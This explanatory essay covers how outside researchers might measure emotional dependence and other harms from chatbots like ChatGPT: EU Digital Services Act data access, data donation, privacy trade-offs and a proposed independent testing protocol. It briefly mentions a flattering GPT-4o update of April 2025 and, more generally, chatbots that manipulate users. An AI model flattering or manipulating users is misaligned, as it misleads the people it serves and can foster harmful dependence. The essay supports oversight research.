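The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in this category, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

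The designation may not cover most conversations, because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine based on its ability to search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) notes that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the law, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. But the law also covers "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for counting the chat function as one in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Until regulators or courts decide, it is unclear whether researchers can use the law to study emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

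Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data that anyone can see on the service, which is of little use for studying private conversations. The second covers internal data, for which applicants must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). A national regulator decides whether to send the company a formal request.

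The detailed rules give researchers broad access on paper. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists individual users' engagement histories, A/B test results and change logs among the data researchers can request. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but the regulator may impose stricter security. Researchers might have to analyse the data on a protected system without taking a copy away.

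In practice, the second route has been slow.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Applications opened |
| February 2026 | Goanta and Iamnitchi's team learned that its request for TikTok data had failed |
| May 2026 | Regulators had received 49 applications |
| September 2026 | Regulators had not approved any |

The May figure comes from the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The September figure comes from a talk by Katrin Weller, which Bruns summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

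*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the researchers' application failed on five of seven criteria. They worked full-time at universities but did not prove it because their documents were in the wrong language. The regulator also wanted more detail on their independence, their security measures, the data they needed and how they would publish without exposing anyone. They advise future applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

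Regulators have 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide, so a team that applied for OpenAI's data in January 2027 might hear in about May. OpenAI could then ask for changes to the request or for mediation. The law firm Matheson notes that a company may also be able to appeal in Ireland, where most large platforms have their EU base.

Enforcement can take much longer. The Commission provisionally found in July 2024 that the social network X was denying researchers access even to public data. It later fined X, and in July 2026 it accepted a compliance plan and gave X six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Researchers may wait two and a half years from the first finding for access the law already required.

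Companies can also dispute what they must provide, because the Act does not define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) reports that platforms tend to interpret the term as totals and ready-made, anonymous datasets. Totals would hide a small group of badly harmed users and would not let researchers follow the same person over time. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones highly superficial.

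The most important limit is that researchers can request only data that exists, so a company could protect itself by not collecting data on harms. Article 40 does not oblige OpenAI, for example, to ask users whether they are lonely, and if it never asks, it has no answers to hand over.

The required yearly audits may not fill this gap. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, points out that companies choose their own auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the resulting reports as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedure for assessing risks to well-being, but if that procedure includes no survey of users, the audit won't show how users are doing.

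The Act may be useful sooner for studying commercial influence. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets in August 2026, and it will have to publish a searchable record of them. Advertisers supply hints about which conversations suit their products. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that publishing these hints would show whether a company can ask for its advertisements to appear when someone describes an illness or a failing relationship, but thinks OpenAI may resist.

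### Getting conversations from users

Researchers can avoid the company through *data donation*, in which users download their own chat history and give it to a study. European data protection law gives people a right to their data. A ChatGPT export contains both sides of each conversation, the time of each message, the model used and the replies the user rated, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026).

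A donated chat history can go back years before the study began, so researchers who recruit people after a product change can still see how those people used the chatbot before it, which no new survey can show. However, the model's name may not be enough to identify the version, because the flattering update of April 2025 and the version that OpenAI restored were both called GPT-4o.

Data donation now works on a fairly large scale. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) extends the method to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Some researchers buy access instead. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) relies on a commercial firm that pays people to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories.

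People who donate their usage data are not typical users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) recontacted 767 people from an earlier donation study, all experienced survey workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and obtained histories from 425 of them (55.4%).

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared Character.AI users who donated their chats with those who declined. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being. Counting signs of distress in the donated chats would therefore probably overstate how common distress is among users. The paper corrects for this with a statistical model of who donates, but the correction depends on assumptions about unmeasured differences. The paper is also inconsistent about whether more intense users were more or less likely to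 donate, a crucial detail for a study of dependence.

People who donate their chat histories can delete embarrassing chats before exporting the rest. The export does not show whether the company had put the donor in an A/B test, and it does not measure the donor's well-being, so researchers need to survey donors as well.

*Browser extensions* can collect chats from services without a convenient export. In the Character.AI study, a Chrome extension gathered each participant's conversations into a file on their own computer, and the participant then uploaded it. An extension can also record new conversations as they happen, or block a service, as in the deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues. In principle, it could randomize a chatbot's manner by adding an instruction to each conversation. But extensions miss whatever people do in phone apps, and people who want privacy are unlikely to install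 an extension.

*Public chat collections* are the easiest to obtain. WildChat, for example, offered free access to ChatGPT through a website in return for permission to publish the conversations. These collections are useful for testing classifiers, but people who know that strangers may read their chats have reason not to confide. Most users also have no lasting account, so researchers can't reliably follow them for months. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from 300 donors, whose conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in two other datasets.

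*Research replicas* give outsiders the most control. Kirk and colleagues could set a chatbot's warmth because they ran the model themselves, and Velez and colleagues built a platform where they could hide persuasion in everyday use. Such studies can show that a feature causes an effect, but not how often a commercial chatbot causes it, because a replica lacks that product's exact model, its memory of the user and the relationship the user has already formed with it. A replica also becomes less representative as commercial products change.

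### What privacy protection costs

Even without names and addresses, a chat history can be harmful if released, since people describe their illnesses, jobs and families. The strongest protections also remove information that researchers need.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the full histories of 36 students but collected no demographic details and kept no link between a history and its donor. This protects the students well, but it also means that nobody can find out whether the lonelier ones used ChatGPT differently, or ask the students how they are a year later. Donors can also lose the ability to withdraw their data. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), participants were told that the researchers could not delete a history on request because they would no longer know whose it was.

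A compromise is to label each participant's history and surveys with the same random code and have a separate organisation keep the list that connects codes to people. Researchers can then follow participants without learning their names, and participants can still withdraw. The organisation destroys the list when the study ends.

Replacing every name with the same label, such as "person", can also hide changes in a user's relationships. If a user mentions Priya every week until June and never again, the friendship may have lapsed, but researchers who see only "person" can't tell Priya from a colleague or a film star. Giving each person a consistent code preserves the pattern, though it slightly raises the risk that someone recognises the user.

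Companies can also publish totals with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. In a common version, the noise added to a count has a standard deviation of

√2 / ε

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With a strict ε of 0.1, this is about 14 people.

Noise matters little for a count of 100,000 but a great deal for a count of a rare harm. In the A/B test with about 75 emotionally attached users in each group of 50,000, adding noise to both counts would raise the smallest increase the test could reliably detect from about 50% to about 90%. Noise would hardly change the average loneliness score of 50,000 people, because one person's answers barely affect that average.

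Minimum group sizes like Clio's have a similar drawback. For rare harms, letting a few approved researchers analyse exact records on a secure system is therefore better than publishing heavily protected totals. The public would then have to rely on those researchers, so more than one team should have access.

### Present duties elsewhere

Several other rules and commitments address chatbots that manipulate or harm people, but they mostly concern what a company does and reports. None of those below requires a company to run a randomized study of how its chatbot affects users.

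| Rule or commitment | What it asks for | Whether it covers effects on users |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025, voluntary) | Developers of the most advanced models assess risks including harmful manipulation | Partly: it covers large-scale distortion of beliefs and behaviour, but does not name emotional dependence as a separate risk |
| California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal users and regular break reminders for minors; yearly reports begin in July 2027 | The reports count referrals to crisis services, not how users fared |
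| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry (opened September 2025) | Seven companies had to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers | Yes, but only through what the companies already measure |
| White House accord (September 2026, voluntary) | Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 | Not yet clear |

The yearly counts under SB 243 will be hard to interpret. If a company reports twice as many crisis referrals as the year before, its chatbot may be harming more people, its classifier may have improved, or the company may have more users. Reporting the number of users and the classifier's error rates alongside the referrals would make the count more useful.

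The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could reveal an internal study like Project Mercury, because the agency can compel companies to answer. The scope of the White House audits is less certain. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by the end of January 2027. An audit could check those controls thoroughly without measuring users' well-being.

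### A division of labour

The company with the warmer chatbot could share its 12-week test with an outside team and a regulator as follows:

1. The regulator or a research funder picks the outside team from a list of qualified applicants. If the company picked, it could choose a friendly one.
2. The company pays the full cost in advance to the team's university, so it can't end the study by withholding money.
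3. The outside team registers the outcomes, the analysis code and the stopping rules, and tests the code on invented data.
4. The company fixes the list of eligible accounts and then randomizes them.
5. The outside team surveys a random sample from both groups and receives the answers directly.
6. The company supplies records of use and a log of every product change, and the team runs the registered analysis.
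7. The team publishes the result, whatever it is, and the regulator can demand the raw records behind it.

The outside team can check the randomization without running it. Each account's group depends on its ID and the name of the test, so a company that chose the name could try hundreds of names and keep one that happened to put the loneliest users in the group given the old version. To prevent this, the team could take the name from a public lottery draw held after the company has fixed the list of accounts. Anyone with access to the list could then recalculate which group each account belonged in.

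Sending survey answers straight to the team also prevents the company from losing answers in a way that hides a harm. Suppose 5,000 people in each group answer, and 1,000 are lonely with the old version and 1,100 with the new one. The difference of two percentage points is statistically significant. If the company handled the answers and lost those of 60 lonely people from the new group, the gap would shrink to about one point and no longer be significant. The missing answers would look like ordinary non-response.

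The regulator's power matters most for records that only the company holds. The outside team can't see whether every account received its assigned version, or whether the company left an awkward change out of the log. The regulator could check the log against the company's servers in a random sample of studies. It could also demand results from A/B tests that the company ran without an outside team, since the company could hide those most easily.

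The contract should give the company 30 days to point out factual errors and private information in the draft, but no right to block publication or delay it further. The company must be free to withdraw a dangerous version at once, but if it halts a study, the contract should require the team to publish the data collected so far and the company's reason for stopping. If Meta had signed such a contract for Project Mercury, readers could have weighed the pilot's findings against Stone's objection years before a court case exposed them.

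No contract can stop a company from describing the results too favourably. The team can limit the damage by publishing a short same-day statement of what the study can't show, such as effects that take longer than 12 weeks to appear.

A company could reserve the full procedure for major changes to a chatbot's personality, memory or advertising, so that outsiders don't delay minor ones, such as a change to a button. To avoid exposing what it plans to release, it could keep the registered plan confidential until the version is public, provided that the registry has already recorded the plan's date and contents.

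The larger obstacle is that a company can decline to take part. The Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess risks to mental well-being but leaves it considerable freedom to choose how. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring the largest chatbot companies to measure a few outcomes, such as loneliness and emotional dependence, in random samples of users before and after major changes to their chatbots. This would produce data that researchers could request.
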